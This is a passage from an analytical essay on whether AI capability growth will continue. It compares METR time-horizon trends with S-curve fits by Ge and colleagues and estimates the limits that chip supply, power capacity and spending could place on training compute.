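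None seems to have done so. The best 50% horizon in METR's results that year was about five hours, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which suggests a best 80% horizon of 50 to 75 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August, but the best score by then was about 75%.

By November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters thought they had been too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it did historically, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%. They looked for the flaw in their forecasting model but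 reached no strong conclusion. They now think a company in 2027 would probably prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI.

The 1.7 depends on METR's judgement that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, and METR's reasons for that judgement are mostly redacted. Whether *AI 2027* is ahead of reality or behind it also depends on what one measures. Naam finds the opposite result, that the scenario overstates the tasks agents can reliably do inside OpenAI and Google by more than 100 times.

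### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

The most precise argument for a plateau uses METR's own data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a single S-curve to their time horizons:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, σ is the logistic function, and the other two numbers set the curve's steepness and timing. The fitted curve inflects on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its 2025 study, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

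The ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection point. According to tdo, OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 92 minutes, and Grok 4 in July with 110 minutes. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

| Model | Time horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.5 |
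| Best public models, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 8 |

METR published its result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, so the curve was already out of date when the preprint came out.

The later results come from different tasks, but that can't explain the gap. METR (2026) found that switching to its January tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives 5.3 hours, less than a fifth of 27 hours.

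### Fitting minutes or fitting logarithms

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from METR using much the same data, mainly because they measured errors differently. Both looked for the curve with the smallest total squared error. METR measured each error on a logarithmic scale, while Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the horizons themselves.

Suppose a curve predicts twice the measured horizon for both GPT-4 (8.5 minutes on the original tasks) and GPT-5 (137 minutes).

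| | Error in minutes | Squared | Error in doublings | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.5 | 72 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 18,769 | 1 | 1 |

When a curve is fitted to the values in minutes, GPT-5 counts about 260 times as much as GPT-4. The best curve must therefore pass close to the newest few models, but it can miss the earliest ones by a large factor with almost no effect on the fit. The record rose only from 92 to 137 minutes between April and August 2025, which looks much like the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic scale, all the models count equally, so the long exponential rise before 2025 has far more influence.

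Ge and colleagues report that their S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they scored both curves on error in minutes, which only the S-curve was fitted to minimise, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Logarithms suit this data better because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. METR might measure a short horizon to within a minute, but it can't measure a 12-hour one that precisely. Fitting minutes would reveal a slowdown sooner, though, because the newest models would be the first to show it. A fit to six years of logarithms could hide a slowdown for some time, as it hid part of the acceleration after 2024.

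METR also has a more general objection to S-curves. When only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. For example, one of the two fits puts the inflection point far in the future, while the other puts it in June 2025.

### Several S-curves that look like one exponential

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which reasoning multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

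horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, ordinary language models were already levelling off when reasoning models arrived and kept overall progress going.

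This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when METR's seven-month trend gives a horizon of about 5 hours, and then flattens. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then and reasoning was about halfway to its ceiling, the combined horizon could at most roughly double, to around 10 hours. The best public models had passed 10 hours by November.

The idea behind the model is more useful than its dates. Suppose three new methods each eventually make the time horizon ten times longer, following S-curves with midpoints in years 2, 4 and 6.

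| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Combined gain | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 19 | 3.0 times |
| 4 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 63 | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 185 | 2.9 times |
| 6 | 10 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 541 | 2.9 times |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 891 | 1.6 times |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 984 | 1.1 times |

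For five years the combined gain grows about threefold a year, which would look almost perfectly straight on a logarithmic chart. Growth then stops within two years because nobody has found a fourth method. The chart for years 1 to 6 contains almost no warning of this, but looking at each method separately would show that the first two had reached their limits and the third was halfway to its own.

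Ge and colleagues prove a related result for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. In their version, all the curves start growing at once, so the product grows fastest at the beginning and slows as each curve levels off. After the last inflection point, it can grow only a little more.

Extrapolating METR's trend therefore means predicting that new methods will keep arriving soon enough to sustain it. They have for several years, and AI's help with research may be the next such method, but we can't tell from the trend whether another will follow. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle this.

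They also describe their work as a rival hypothesis rather than a forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The 27-hour result refutes their particular ceilings, but a plateau is still possible because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would fit all the results so far.

### The largest training run's share of new chips

Forecasters can also look for limits in the inputs, which have clearer units. If training compute grows fivefold each year while the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest training run's share of that new supply doubles each year.

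How long this can last depends on the starting share. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that the total roughly tripled that year, so they added about 13 million. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, a year's new chips could do

13 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP

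in a year. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is about 0.6% of that. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have been about 2%.

A realistic limit for one training run might be an eighth of all new chips, assuming a single company buys a quarter of the supply and uses half of those chips for the run.

| Starting share in September 2026 | Years until one-eighth | Years until all new chips |
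|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 5.6 |

On these assumptions, fivefold growth could continue until sometime between 2029 and early 2031. The starting share is a rough estimate, but being off by a factor of two would change the date by only a year.

By public estimates, which may miss a larger run, the largest training run has lately grown only 1.7-fold a year. The supply of chips has grown faster, so the largest run's share of it has been falling, and the room to grow by taking a larger share may not be shrinking.

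A whole company would reach the limit sooner, because it also needs chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. The price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, which suggests that supply was already tight.

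The length of training runs is also close to its limit. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train a model for more than about nine months and expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

### Power and construction

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 17 gigawatts in 2027 and 154 in 2029. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI had identified by July 2026 was a 1.1-gigawatt site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and which cost about $35 billion. OpenAI alone would need about 140 sites of that size by 2029.

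OpenAI doesn't seem to expect this. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, slower than before but still very fast. Better chips make up part of the difference, as OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of the two years when its power capacity tripled.

Installing chips takes little time, but building sites and connecting them to enough electricity takes longer. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install them in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. In April 2026 Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new capacity, which will arrive over several years.

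A company that needs computing power quickly can rent it from a rival instead. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The deal did not add any chips to the world's supply.

### Money

According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output and 3% of US GDP. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it already takes up most of their operating profits. By the third quarter it was on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate.

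Eventually the leading AI companies will use most of the world's AI chips and will be able to grow only as fast as the total supply. For their computing power to keep quadrupling each year, world spending would then have to grow by

4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year

even if chips continued to improve by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The last figure is roughly a sixth of what the whole world produces today. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

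AI companies' revenue supports the case for continued growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Its compute spending was due to reach about $6 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $24 billion. A company with that much revenue can pay for a lot of chips without relying on investors. But Epoch AI thinks this revenue growth is almost certainly unsustainable, and Anthropic's compute spending has kept rising too.

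Supply could also grow faster than the trend. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Better use of chips also increases capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. That gain applies to running finished models and may not carry over to training.

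Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing, because companies would still be adding chips to those they already have. If they added 13 million H100-equivalents every year to the 20 million they had in 2025, the total would grow by 65% in the first year, 39% in the second and 28% in the third. Better chips and software would add to this, but the number of chips would grow linearly instead of exponentially.

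These limits have the same weakness as Carey's in 2018, because they assume that the most anyone would spend is fixed. They also matter less if AI takes over AI research before they are reached. Lifland and colleagues now expect that to happen in 2027, two to four years before the largest training run would reach an eighth of new supply. If they are wrong again, this time by predicting it too early, companies may have to find the next improvements while their computing power grows more slowly.
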